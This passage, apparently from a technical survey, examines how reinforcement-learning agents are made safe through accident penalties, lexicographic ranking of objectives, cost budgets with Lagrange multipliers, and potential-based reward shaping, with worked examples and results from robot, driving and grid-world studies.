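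*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar argument for discounted tasks without chance events. After an accident, the agent receives −C on every later step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to an accident within H steps. Until then, the agent can earn at most r_max per step, while a safe action lets it earn at least r_min per step for ever. Comparing the two returns gives

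C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if the accident is at most 10 steps away, and about 1.73 if it may be 100 steps away. Discounting gives later accidents less weight, so the penalty must be larger to compensate.

D and C are hard to measure outside small worlds. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, and when it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest minus the highest. For example, if its estimates range from −3 to 1, the reward is −4. This rule assumes that C is 1, so the proof no longer covers tasks with chance events. However, accidents lower the estimated values, which increases the penalty. If an accident is unavoidable from some states, the penalty could keep growing, because each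 increase further lowers the value of those states.

In tests on a grid world with lava, the fixed reward for entering the lava ranged from −5 to 0. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty gave a good compromise between safety and learning speed, and it grew when the agent's moves became less reliable.

They also modified a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, so that any collision ended the episode. Two methods that enforce a cost budget still collided often, even with a budget of zero. The agent with the estimated penalty collided far less but earned lower returns. Ending the episode at a collision suits their method, which applies only to unsafe states that end the episode. The method also treats all accidents as equally bad, so breaking a vase receives the same penalty as hitting a child. In *An Unreasonably Simple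 Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) recommend setting the penalty to the same difference between the highest and lowest values, which they say works with any base algorithm and needs no tuning.

### Ranking safety first

The designer can avoid choosing a weight by ranking the objectives. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the agent maximises safety first and uses the task reward only to choose between equally safe policies. It would choose the harmless policy even if a fourth policy earned 1,000 points and did 0.001 units of harm. Thresholded lexicographic ordering differs in that it ignores any safety above a set threshold.

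*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns separate Q-values for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the highest, then takes the one with the highest task value. It learns its task values on the assumption that it will apply the same rule later.

Without a tolerance, the task would almost never affect the agent's choice. If the agent's current safety estimates for two equally safe actions were −1.001 and −1.002, it would pick the first, however slow that action was. A tolerance that is too large allows harmful actions. With τ at 0.3, the robot would treat a difference of 0.25 units of harm as a tie and choose the careful policy.

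Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either the discount factors are below 1 or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions.

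The last condition has to mean the smallest non-zero difference. Otherwise, a tie between two actions would make the smallest difference zero and rule out every tolerance, even though the second objective affects the choice only when actions tie. A designer usually can't calculate this limit in advance. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any tolerance τ, the final loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, many small concessions could therefore add up to a loss of one point of safety.

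A potential on the safety objective disturbs a fixed threshold but not this rule. It shifts the safety values of all actions in a state equally, so their distances from the best action's value stay the same.

For larger problems, Skalse and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the policy directly. These improve safety quickly and the task reward more slowly, while a constraint keeps safety close to the level already reached. They compared two such versions, LA2C and LPPO, and a value-based one with a neural network, LDQN, with three existing methods for constrained problems. Each method ran ten times in each of three environments:

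- In CartSafe, a cart must balance a pole without leaving a safe region. All three lexicographic agents learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer agents, while LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further and earned less.
- In GridNav, an agent must cross a large grid with unsafe squares, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. LDQN was the safest but earned no reward at all. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as two of the existing methods and earned the most.
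- In Intersection, a car must cross a busy junction. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, though all of them learned to reach the destination more often.

LDQN's result in GridNav shows a drawback of a strict ranking. If every route to the goal carries some risk, an agent that never approaches the goal is doing what the designer asked. Skalse and colleagues regard the result at the junction as a graceful failure, because the agents still improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. But a car that can't avoid collisions should probably not keep driving. The designer would need a separate rule for that case, because the ranking sets no minimum standard of safety.

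### From a budget to a penalty

A budget allows some harm but limits it. If J_r(π) is the expected discounted task reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, the constrained problem is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. (If the designer shapes the costs, the budget may have to shift, as a threshold does.) The standard method moves the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

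L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d].

Both J_r and J_c are expected sums over the same steps, so we can combine them:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)] + λd.

The last term is the same for every policy. For a fixed λ, the agent therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. After each round of training, the program adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_c(π) − d]).

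Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Developers also use such multipliers when training language models.

Let the robot's budget be 0.5 units of harm, with η at 2 and λ starting at 0. The first three updates go like this:

| Update | λ | Scores: fast, careful, harmless | Policy | Harm minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
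| 1 | 0 | 10, 9, 7 | Fast | +0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9, 8.75, 7 | Fast | +0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8, 8.5, 7 | Careful | −0.25 | 1.5 |

At the fourth update, the robot is careful again and λ falls to 1. The robot then goes back to the fast policy, and λ returns to 2. This cycle then repeats, with two careful rounds for every fast one.

Over a cycle, the average harm is exactly 0.5 and the average reward is 9.33, the best result within the budget for a robot that may mix policies. No single round achieves this result. Each fast round does twice the permitted harm, and if training stops on one, the robot keeps the fast policy. The fast and careful policies tie at the ideal multiplier of 4/3, but the robot would still have to mix them in the right proportion.

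### Overshoot and oscillation

A larger η makes the swings worse. With η at 20, the first update raises λ from 0 to 10. The harmless policy is now the best, but it is 0.5 under budget, so the next update brings λ back to 0. The robot alternates between the fast and harmless policies. The average harm is still 0.5, but the average reward drops to 8.5.

A small η doesn't solve the problem if the agent is slow to change its policy. Suppose η is 2 again and λ has reached 2, which should be enough to make the robot careful. If its neural network takes seven more rounds to move away from the fast policy, λ rises to 9. By then the harmless policy is the best, so the robot overshoots the careful one. The multiplier then has to fall a long way before the robot becomes productive again, and the agent may be slow to respond to that as well.

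*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that acts as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. Its size depends on the slope of the expected cost, which is how much that cost changes when the network's parameters change. If the cost is 0.5 over budget and the slope is 10, a parameter change of length 0.05 should remove the excess. If the slope is 0.1, the change has to be 100 times as long. An ordinary multiplier update is proportional to λ times the slope, so its steps get shorter as the slope gets flatter, when they need to get longer.

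Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), replaces λ during a violation with

λ + α · (excess cost)/(slope²).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove at once. The correction disappears when the agent is within budget, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that the same policies satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum in the altered problem as in the original. Unlike the budget, the correction therefore doesn't change which policy is best, only how the agent reaches it.

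The nine tasks used to test CSPO came from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In five, a simulated body must move forward without going too fast, and in the other four a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. The cost budget was 25 for every task. Each method ran five times, and the scores are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, excluding the most extreme results. The table compares CSPO with one of the eleven baselines, PPO-Lag, a widely used method with an ordinary multiplier.

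| Task | CSPO return | CSPO cost | PPO-Lag return | PPO-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 | 24.5 | 3,134 | 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 | 15.5 | 1,841 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 1,692 | 7.1 | 607 | 22.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 | 18.0 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 | 4.8 | 64.3 | 30.5 |
| CarButton | 0.70 | 23.4 | 0.52 | 25.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| PointButton | 10.2 | 24.4 | 9.1 | 24.1 |
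| PointGoal | 23.8 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

CSPO's average cost was within budget on every task, while PPO-Lag exceeded the budget on four. CSPO also had the higher return on every task except CarGoal, where PPO-Lag was over budget. On HalfCheetah, however, four other baselines stayed within budget and had higher returns than CSPO. One of them, C-TRPO, had a return of 2,749 at a cost of 15.3. Results varied widely between runs on some tasks, including HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

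Taking smaller steps on steep slopes prevents overshooting but prolongs some violations. On Humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 rounds to get back within budget where the slope was gentle and 6.2 where it was steep. The designer also still has to choose α, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for the moving bodies and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. They also propose a version that raises α automatically as the excess grows.

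### Discounting the reward as the budget runs out

A multiplier responds to costs that the agent has already run up. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also train a network to predict future costs. Let x be the cost so far in the episode plus the predicted cost of the rest. Their method multiplies each reward by

f(x) = [bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1)] · (1 − bˣ⁻ᵈ),

where b is a constant greater than 1. With b at 3 and a budget of 25, the multiplying factor changes like this:

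| Total expected cost | 0 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

The agent keeps almost its full reward until it has nearly used up the budget. Beyond the budget, the factor turns rewards into losses. This works only if the original rewards are positive. At an expected cost of 27, for example, a step that normally earns −1 earns +8, so the agent has a reason to stay over budget. Adding a constant to every reward could prevent this, but it may also change which policy is best if episodes vary in length.

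Early in training, poor predictions could make the agent too cautious to learn the task. Zhang and Guo therefore start with twice the real budget and tighten it over the first 50 rounds, about 15 per cent of training. When they removed this schedule, the agent earned much less reward in a harder navigation task.

Zhang and Guo compared their method with four baselines on six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each and a cost limit of 25. They report learning curves instead of final scores. Their agent stayed close to the limit on all six tasks and earned more reward than PPO-Lag and CPQ, the two baselines that also roughly respected it. Standard PPO, which ignores costs, and CPO, a constrained method, earned more on some tasks but greatly exceeded the limit. Larger values of b enforced the limit better but slightly reduced the reward. Unlike Belouadah and colleagues, Zhang and Guo don't prove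 that their modified reward has the same solution as the constrained problem. The factor already cuts the reward by a third at an expected cost of 24, which is within the limit.

### At the optimum, on average or in every episode

A sufficient weight and a ranking give guarantees about the optimal policy, but the agent may have many accidents before reaching it. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning. The guarantees also don't cover an agent that stops short of the optimum, as the margin of 0.012 in the Public Civility Game illustrates.

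A budget limits average harm, and CSTRL applies that limit during learning too. But the robot that followed CSTRL's lottery still broke a vase on some trips. An ordinary multiplier also allows this, because it responds only to the average.

To enforce a budget in every episode, the agent has to know how much of it remains. Jiang, Mai and colleagues include the accumulated cost in the state and penalise only the episodes that exceed the limit. *Saute RL* also moves the constraint into the state and changes the objective, aiming to meet the constraint with probability one. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the resulting problem, though it has more states to learn about. Adding this kind of information to the state also lets an agent apply a non-linear utility to each trip.

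A designer who uses a finite penalty for exceeding the budget must again decide how large to make it. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 points to the task return but breaks the budget on 1 per cent of trips. The penalty must exceed 200 to make the robot avoid the shortcut. If the shortcut breaks the budget on only 0.01 per cent of trips, the penalty must exceed 20,000. A finite penalty can therefore rule out every violation only if the designer knows the smallest risk the robot could gain from taking, and if the robot has at least one policy that never breaks the budget.

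## Robots and driving: rewards built from ranked requirements

The designer has to choose the numbers for weights, tolerances and budgets. A car can require many such choices, since more than 200 rules can bear on a single driving decision. In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) proposed a method in which the designer only sorts the requirements into three classes and a program turns the sorted list into a potential. A longer version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests from five simulated tasks to eight.

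### From a list of requirements to one potential

The running example is a small race car on a track between walls, with seven requirements. Staying clear of the walls is a safety requirement, and completing a lap in the time allowed is the target. The other five concern comfort: the car should stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change its commands smoothly. The requirements can conflict, because a car that neither slows down nor steers sharply will hit the wall at a tight bend. Safety therefore ranks above the target, and the target above comfort. Requirements within a class are not ranked.

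Each requirement gets a score r between 0 and 1 in every state. For safety the score is 1 while the car meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The other scores are graded. If f(s) ≥ 0 expresses the requirement and l is the lowest value that f can take, the score is

r = 1 − min(0, f(s))/l,

so it falls in proportion to the violation. For the target, this is simply the fraction of the lap completed. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, and adds up the results:

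Ψ(s) = Σ_φ [Π r(φ′, s)] · r(φ, s),

where the product runs over every requirement φ′ that ranks above φ. With one safety requirement and five comfort scores c₁ to c₅, this becomes

Ψ = r_safe + r_safe · r_lap + r_safe · r_lap · (c₁ + … + c₅).

Berducci and colleagues set the comfortable speed at 2.0 to 3.5 metres per second. Suppose the top speed is 4 metres per second and safety means keeping a small minimum distance from the walls. One car has completed 40 per cent of the lap and is driving along the centre line at 1 metre per second. Another has completed 60 per cent and is driving beside a wall at 3.75 metres per second.

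| Score | Slow and centred | Fast and too close | Fast, just outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lap | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Centre line | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum speed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum speed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gentle steering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth commands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Potential Ψ | 3.20 | 0 | 3.82 |

Once the fast car crosses the margin, its progress adds nothing to its potential. A centimetre earlier, its potential was higher than the slow car's, and only the centre-line score, which measures comfort, indicated that it was nearing the wall. A graded safety score would fall earlier, but a slight violation would then reduce the potential only slightly, and progress could offset the loss.

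With a single safety requirement, any safe state has a potential of at least 1 and any unsafe state has 0, so the potential puts safety first. It does not always keep the lower-ranked requirements in order. The lap is supposed to matter more than comfort, but a car halfway round in perfect comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4, while a car 80 per cent of the way round whose comfort scores add up to 1 has only 2.6.

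### Optimal for which reward?

The agent's reward is R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), where R is the base reward. Berducci and colleagues use the invariance theorem of 1999 to prove that a policy that is optimal for this sum is also optimal for R. But R is 1 when the car completes the lap and 0 otherwise. Crashing and running out of time both end the episode with a base reward of 0.

A bold policy might finish 95 per cent of its laps and crash on the rest, while a cautious one finishes 90 per cent and otherwise runs out of time four-fifths of the way round. The base reward gives them 0.95 and 0.90, so the bold policy ranks higher, although anyone who puts safety first would choose the cautious one. Wherever the theorem applies, the ranking inside the potential can't correct this. The base reward also leaves out comfort, so a jerky lap earns the same reward as a smooth one.

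It is doubtful, though, that the theorem applies to the method as published. In episodes that end, the final potential has to be zero. Here it is 0 after a crash, but between 2 and 7 after a finished lap, and the formula contains no step that cancels it. Without discounting, the shaped return is then R plus the final potential, minus the starting potential of 1. If the comfort scores at the end of a lap add up to 4, the outcomes compare like this:

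| Outcome | Base reward | Final potential | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished lap | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Out of time at 80 per cent | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The bold policy now averages 5.65 and the cautious one 5.80. The uncancelled potential makes the cautious policy score higher, but only by changing which policy is optimal.

Discounting alters the objective too. The proof assumes γ = 1 and leaves γ out of the shaping reward, while the published training settings use γ = 0.99. Over an episode of T steps the discounted shaping rewards then add up to

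−Ψ(s₀) + γᵀ⁻¹Ψ(s_T) + (1 − γ)[Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Ψ(s_T₋₁)].

The last term adds 1 per cent of the potential to the agent's reward at every step, so a comfortable ride keeps increasing the return for as long as it lasts.

Setting the final potentials to zero without also restoring γ would make matters worse. A car that has stopped just short of the finishing line, with every comfort score at 1 except minimum speed, has a potential of about 6. Crossing the line would give it a reward of 1 − 6 = −5. If it waits 100 steps for the time limit instead, it loses the 6 points later, which after discounting reduces its return by only about 2.2. With both corrections the theorem would hold again, but a crash and a timeout would again have equal value. The designer would then have to build safety into the base reward. In the example, any penalty above 1 for a crash makes the cautious policy better,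 but the method was meant to spare the designer from choosing such a number.

### What the trained robots did

The eight tasks in *HPRS* include balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft beside an obstacle, walking on two or four legs, driving a lap alone and driving behind another car. *HPRS* compares its agents with others trained on expert-written rewards for each task, two weighted sums of the requirements, and two rewards based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never touch a wall". One weighted sum gave all requirements the same weight. The other gave target requirements half the weight of safety requirements, and comfort requirements half the weight of target requirements.

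Each reward has its own scale, so Berducci and colleagues compared the policies using a separate score that was not used in training. An episode gets 1 point if it is safe throughout, half a point for reaching the target, and up to a quarter of a point for the share of time it meets the comfort requirements, so a safe episode always scores higher than an unsafe one. They also published success rates, which are easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage of episodes that were safe, followed by the percentage that were safe and reached the target. They trained ten agents per task with each method and tested each agent in 50 episodes.

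| Task | Ranked potential | Experts' reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 92, 87 | 87, 78 | 94, 90 | 88, 78 |
| Lunar lander | 91, 91 | 98, 72 | 91, 91 | 94, 91 |
| Two-legged walker | 96, 96 | 99, 99 | 40, 40 | 43, 43 |
| Walker on rough ground | 85, 85 | 84, 29 | 7, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Driving alone | 97, 73 | 74, 74 | 99, 69 | 96, 75 |
| Following a car | 100, 99 | 97, 97 | 74, 73 | 82, 81 |
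| Four-legged robot | 90, 90 | 96, 96 | 85, 73 | 94, 7 |
| Humanoid | 99, 74 | 99, 99 | 88, 0 | 95, 0 |

The ranked potential was the most consistent method. Its rate of safe success never fell below 73 per cent, whereas both weighted sums failed completely on the humanoid. The agents with logic-based rewards did far worse, mostly because they either rushed unsafely towards the target or stayed safe without reaching it. On rough ground, one of them was safe in 98 per cent of episodes and succeeded in none.

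However, the method was the safest only when following a car. The claim that it stays within 5 per cent of the best result rests on a combined measure that includes comfort. On the humanoid, it finished safely far less often than the experts' reward did.

When the car drove alone, it completed 73 per cent of laps with the ranked potential and 74 per cent with the experts' reward, so the two would score about the same on the base reward. That score would miss a large difference in safety, because the other 26 per cent of laps with the experts' reward all ended in crashes, compared with 3 per cent of laps with the ranked potential. The experiments don't show whether the lower crash rate came from easier learning or from the changed objective.

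When Berducci and colleagues left the comfort requirements out of the potential, the car stayed below the maximum speed 36 per cent of the time instead of 99, and its commands were smooth 32 per cent of the time instead of 70. They conclude that comfort requirements helped in every task, but some individual requirements were met less often. With all five included, the car stayed above its minimum speed 48 per cent of the time, down from 89, and the following car kept its minimum distance 55 per cent of the time, down from 85.

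The trained driving policies then controlled race cars a tenth of normal size. The cars detected the walls with a laser scanner, and the policies set a new speed and steering angle ten times a second. During training, the simulator had varied the strength of the steering and motor and the noise in the speed sensor, so that the policies wouldn't depend on the exact properties of one car. One car completed a lap of a 21-metre track, and another followed a leading car. These demonstrations have no published count of laps or collisions, so they provide little evidence of how safe the real cars were.

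The method has so far handled at most seven requirements. It also needs scores that change smoothly, which may not exist for systems that jump between states.

### What published driving rewards ask for

Potentials remain unusual in robotics. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, researchers have mostly studied them in grid worlds and other simple systems, while most successful robots learned from simpler, direct rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined such rewards in 19 publications on driving, ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks for faults in a reward, and most of these checks need no trained agent. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning that it may be.

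| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping with no guarantee that it is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of the 8 of these examined in detail, none discussed a guarantee |
| Does it order outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept only as much risk as people would? | 0 of 9 passed |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; one car hugged the track centre at the expense of a better line |
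| Does it leave out something that matters? | Not counted |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it until the agent behaved well? | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| Is the description of the problem incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. The third asks how likely success must be before driving is worth the risk. If p is the probability at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked, then

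G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Then p is 0.9, so a car that crashes once for every nine successful trips, or once every 95 kilometres, averages the same reward as one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American accident statistics. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at least as well as a parked one. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

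The same exemption could cover a model race car, but the checks are still informative about the ranked potential. Its designers kept the shaping separate from the base reward, as Knox and colleagues recommend, which was not true of any of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely. The base reward fails the second check because a crash and a parked car both earn 0. If the final potentials are left uncancelled and there is no discounting, a crash earns −1, a parked car 0 and a perfect lap 7. That passes the second check but puts p at one in eight, so a car that crashed seven times for every perfect lap would score the same as one that stayed parked.

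Heavy penalties for crashes can teach an agent that is still learning not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this danger but argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or giving collisions a small weight at first and raising it to the true value as the agent improves.

### Adding the behaviour terms later

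Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested a schedule of this kind for terms that discourage jerky movement or wasted effort. Such terms can stop a robot from learning anything, because standing still is the easiest way to save energy. Their reward is

(1 − w) · R_task + w · R_behaviour.

The agent first trains with w = 0. When its task reward stops improving, the program raises w gradually to the value the designer wants. It stores the two rewards of every past step separately, so it can recompute their sum with the current w and reuse the early experience.

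On four tasks with a robot arm and a final w of 0.25, the staged agents succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for agents trained on the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot, the figures were 65.8 and 52.4 per cent. These averages come from only three training runs per setting. In some tasks the staged agents earned less total reward, but this matters little because it happened mostly where the ordinary agents had collected reward from the behaviour terms without learning the task. Larger values of w reduced success for the staged agents too, but they still succeeded more often than the ordinary agents.

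By the end of the schedule, both kinds of agent are maximising the same reward, so the order of training changes which policy they find but doesn't change which policy is optimal. The order also affects safety during training. If obstacle avoidance is one of the later terms, the robot has no reason to avoid obstacles during the first stage, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a workshop.

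### Separate value estimates

Another option is to use all the rewards from the start but learn their values separately. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into subgoals and trains a network to predict a Q-value for each. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the predictions.

If the weights are fixed, learning a separate value for each reward should make no difference in theory, because for any policy the value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the separate values. In practice, agents that added the rewards together before learning failed on the harder kitchen tasks and needed more experience elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues suspect that predicting nearby subgoals teaches the network features it also needs for the distant one.

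To test this, they froze a policy trained by imitation, had it propose four actions at a time, and used the value network to choose among them. On a tea-arranging task, success rose from 23 to 55 per cent with separate values and stayed at 23 per cent with a single value for the final goal. On a tool-hanging task, it rose from 32 to 77 per cent with separate values and to 44 per cent with the single value.

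Saxena and colleagues also tried estimating separate values for finishing a task and for avoiding obstacles. This agent performed better and learned more steadily than one trained on the sum of the two rewards, even with the best weights for that sum. They call the result a proof of concept. Better estimates don't determine how much weight avoidance should get, and an agent that estimates the risk correctly may still accept it.

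### Penalising closeness

The ranked potential drops only when the car crosses the safety margin. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, use a penalty that keeps growing inside the margin. Their robot arm adapts a movement that a person has demonstrated, while obstacles move around it. For each sampled point on the end of the arm that is closer to an obstacle than a set margin, the reward falls by

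β/(d + ε),

where d is the distance, β sets the strength, and ε is a small number that keeps the penalty finite. With β at 1, ε at 1 centimetre and a margin of 10, a point 9 centimetres away costs 10 per step if we measure in metres. At 5 centimetres it costs about 17, at 1 centimetre 50, and on contact 100.

This penalty is not cancelled when the arm moves away, as a potential-based one would be, so a path that lingers near an obstacle earns less total reward than one that avoids it. A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty, as it can any finite penalty.

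A further reward favours adjustments that point away from obstacles. It depends on an adjustment's direction, not its length, so three small moves away and one large move back would earn 3 − 1 = 2 before weighting, although the arm ends up where it started. Each episode contains only a short sequence of adjustments, which limits how far an agent could exploit this. Two regularisers also act directly on the policy. One keeps the speed and acceleration close to those of the demonstration, and the other draws the arm towards positions that a planner has found to be safe.

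Haque and colleagues report that their method had more successes and fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with in simulated tests on two tasks with moving objects. They also transferred the learned policy to a real arm. They state that the distance penalty and the direction reward encourage the arm to avoid collisions but do not formally guarantee safety.

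## When harmless shaping still spoils learning

The misleading potential in Deep Sea Treasure slowed learning, but the agents had enough episodes to recover. The theorem on potentials guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't limit how long an agent may take to find that policy. Training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, and the agent keeps whatever policy it has by then. In two studies from 2026, some agents with potential-based shaping ended up with useless policies in tasks that agents without shaping learned.

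### A safe policy that earns nothing

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies at once. A task policy maximises reward, and a backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. Before each action, a program called a shield estimates how likely the agent is to break the rule if it takes that action and then hands control to the backup. If the risk is too high, the backup acts instead. Suppose the limits on risk at each step add up to 1 per cent, the shield's estimates are correct, and the backup is safe enough at the start. The agent then breaks the rule in at most 1 per cent of episodes, however bad its task policy is.

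A rule may depend on what has already happened. One of the rules requires an agent that enters a square marked B to stay there for another step. Whether the agent has just arrived can't be determined from its position alone, so a small automaton tracks this. The automaton has a normal state, states for unfinished obligations, and a state for a broken rule. The agent learns from both its position and the automaton's state.

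Goodall and Belardinelli tried two ways of shaping the cost that trains the backup. The original cost C is 1 for breaking the rule and 0 otherwise, and the shaped cost is

C + γv(q′) − v(q),

where v(q) is a number attached to automaton state q. In the automated scheme, a program computes v so that it is higher in states closer to a violation. In the cycle-based scheme, v is the number of transitions on the shortest path back to the normal state, which gives the agent a reason to finish its obligations quickly.

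The test world was a 15-by-15 grid in which one move in ten went astray. Each time the agent entered a coloured square, it earned 1 point and restarted from a random starting square. This continued for 250 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested the schemes on QL-λ, an unshielded Q-learner that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from its reward.

| Learner | Automated scheme | Cycle-based scheme |
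|---|---|---|
| RECREG, learning without a model | Slightly unstable, settled on a suboptimal policy | More stable, reached the optimum |
| QL-λ | Collapsed to the safest policy, with no reward | Improved both safety and task reward |

These results come from learning curves, without published final scores. In the main experiments in this world, QL-λ earned about 23 points per episode and kept the rule about B squares in 95 per cent of episodes, so the collapse was a large loss. (It is unclear which rule the shaping test used. Its description names the rule about B squares but gives the automaton 22 states, the size listed elsewhere for a harder rule. The simpler rule needs only four.)

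Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the difficulty of tuning a fixed penalty, since a small change in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward. They don't explain why RECREG did worse with the automated scheme, but a poorly trained backup could explain it. The shield allows an action only if the backup can deal with the consequences, so a weak backup makes it reject useful actions.

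### Did the potentials meet the theorem's conditions?

Goodall and Belardinelli call both schemes potential-based, but the shaping terms don't cancel in RECREG's backup. The backup doesn't discount costs until a violation occurs, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one, whereas the shaping formula uses γ. Each step spent in a state with potential v therefore leaves a shaping cost of −(1 − γ)v. With γ at 0.99 and v at 3, ten such steps lower the total cost by 0.3. A violation costs 100 in total, so the backup could accept up to 0.3 percentage points more risk of violation in exchange for spending those steps with an obligation unfinished. This mismatch affects both schemes, so it can't explain why one worked better.

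The cycle-based scheme also assigns an infinite potential to the state that represents a broken rule. The theorem requires bounded potentials, and in that state the formula subtracts infinity from infinity. A program would have to use a finite number instead, but the published description doesn't give one.

QL-λ discounts its rewards and costs as usual. A fixed multiple of a potential-based term is still potential-based, and the automated potentials are finite. If the program cancels the potential after a violation, the only uncancelled term is at the time limit, and discounting reduces it to about 8 per cent of the final potential. The combination that failed worst therefore probably came closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, while the scheme with the infinite potential helped both learners.

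### Crossing the lava with a limited view

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used the exact potential-based formula and changed only the reward. Their agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening divides the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode, and the agent has 324 steps to cross. It has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of squares in front of it.

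One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and another was the negative shortest walking distance around walls and lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar divided each distance by its value at the start, so every episode began at a potential of −1. They used PPO, a standard algorithm for neural networks, to train ten agents for each setting, 160 in all. They registered their main comparisons in advance.

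| Task and view | Shaping | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned, of 10 | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 | 22.5% |
| | Straight line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 | 53.3% |
| | Walking distance | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | None | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 | 18.7% |
| | Straight line | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 | 58.2% |
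| | Walking distance | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 | 43.0% |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | None | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 | – |
| | Straight line | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0 | – |
| | Walking distance | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3 | – |

"Early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

In LavaCrossing, the walking-distance potential clearly helped, although with the larger view its advantage over no shaping only just reached statistical significance. Agents without shaping failed mainly because they couldn't find the opening. In a separate analysis of such agents, 88 per cent of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the line of lava. The walking distance directs the agent through the opening, while the straight-line distance may direct it into the lava.

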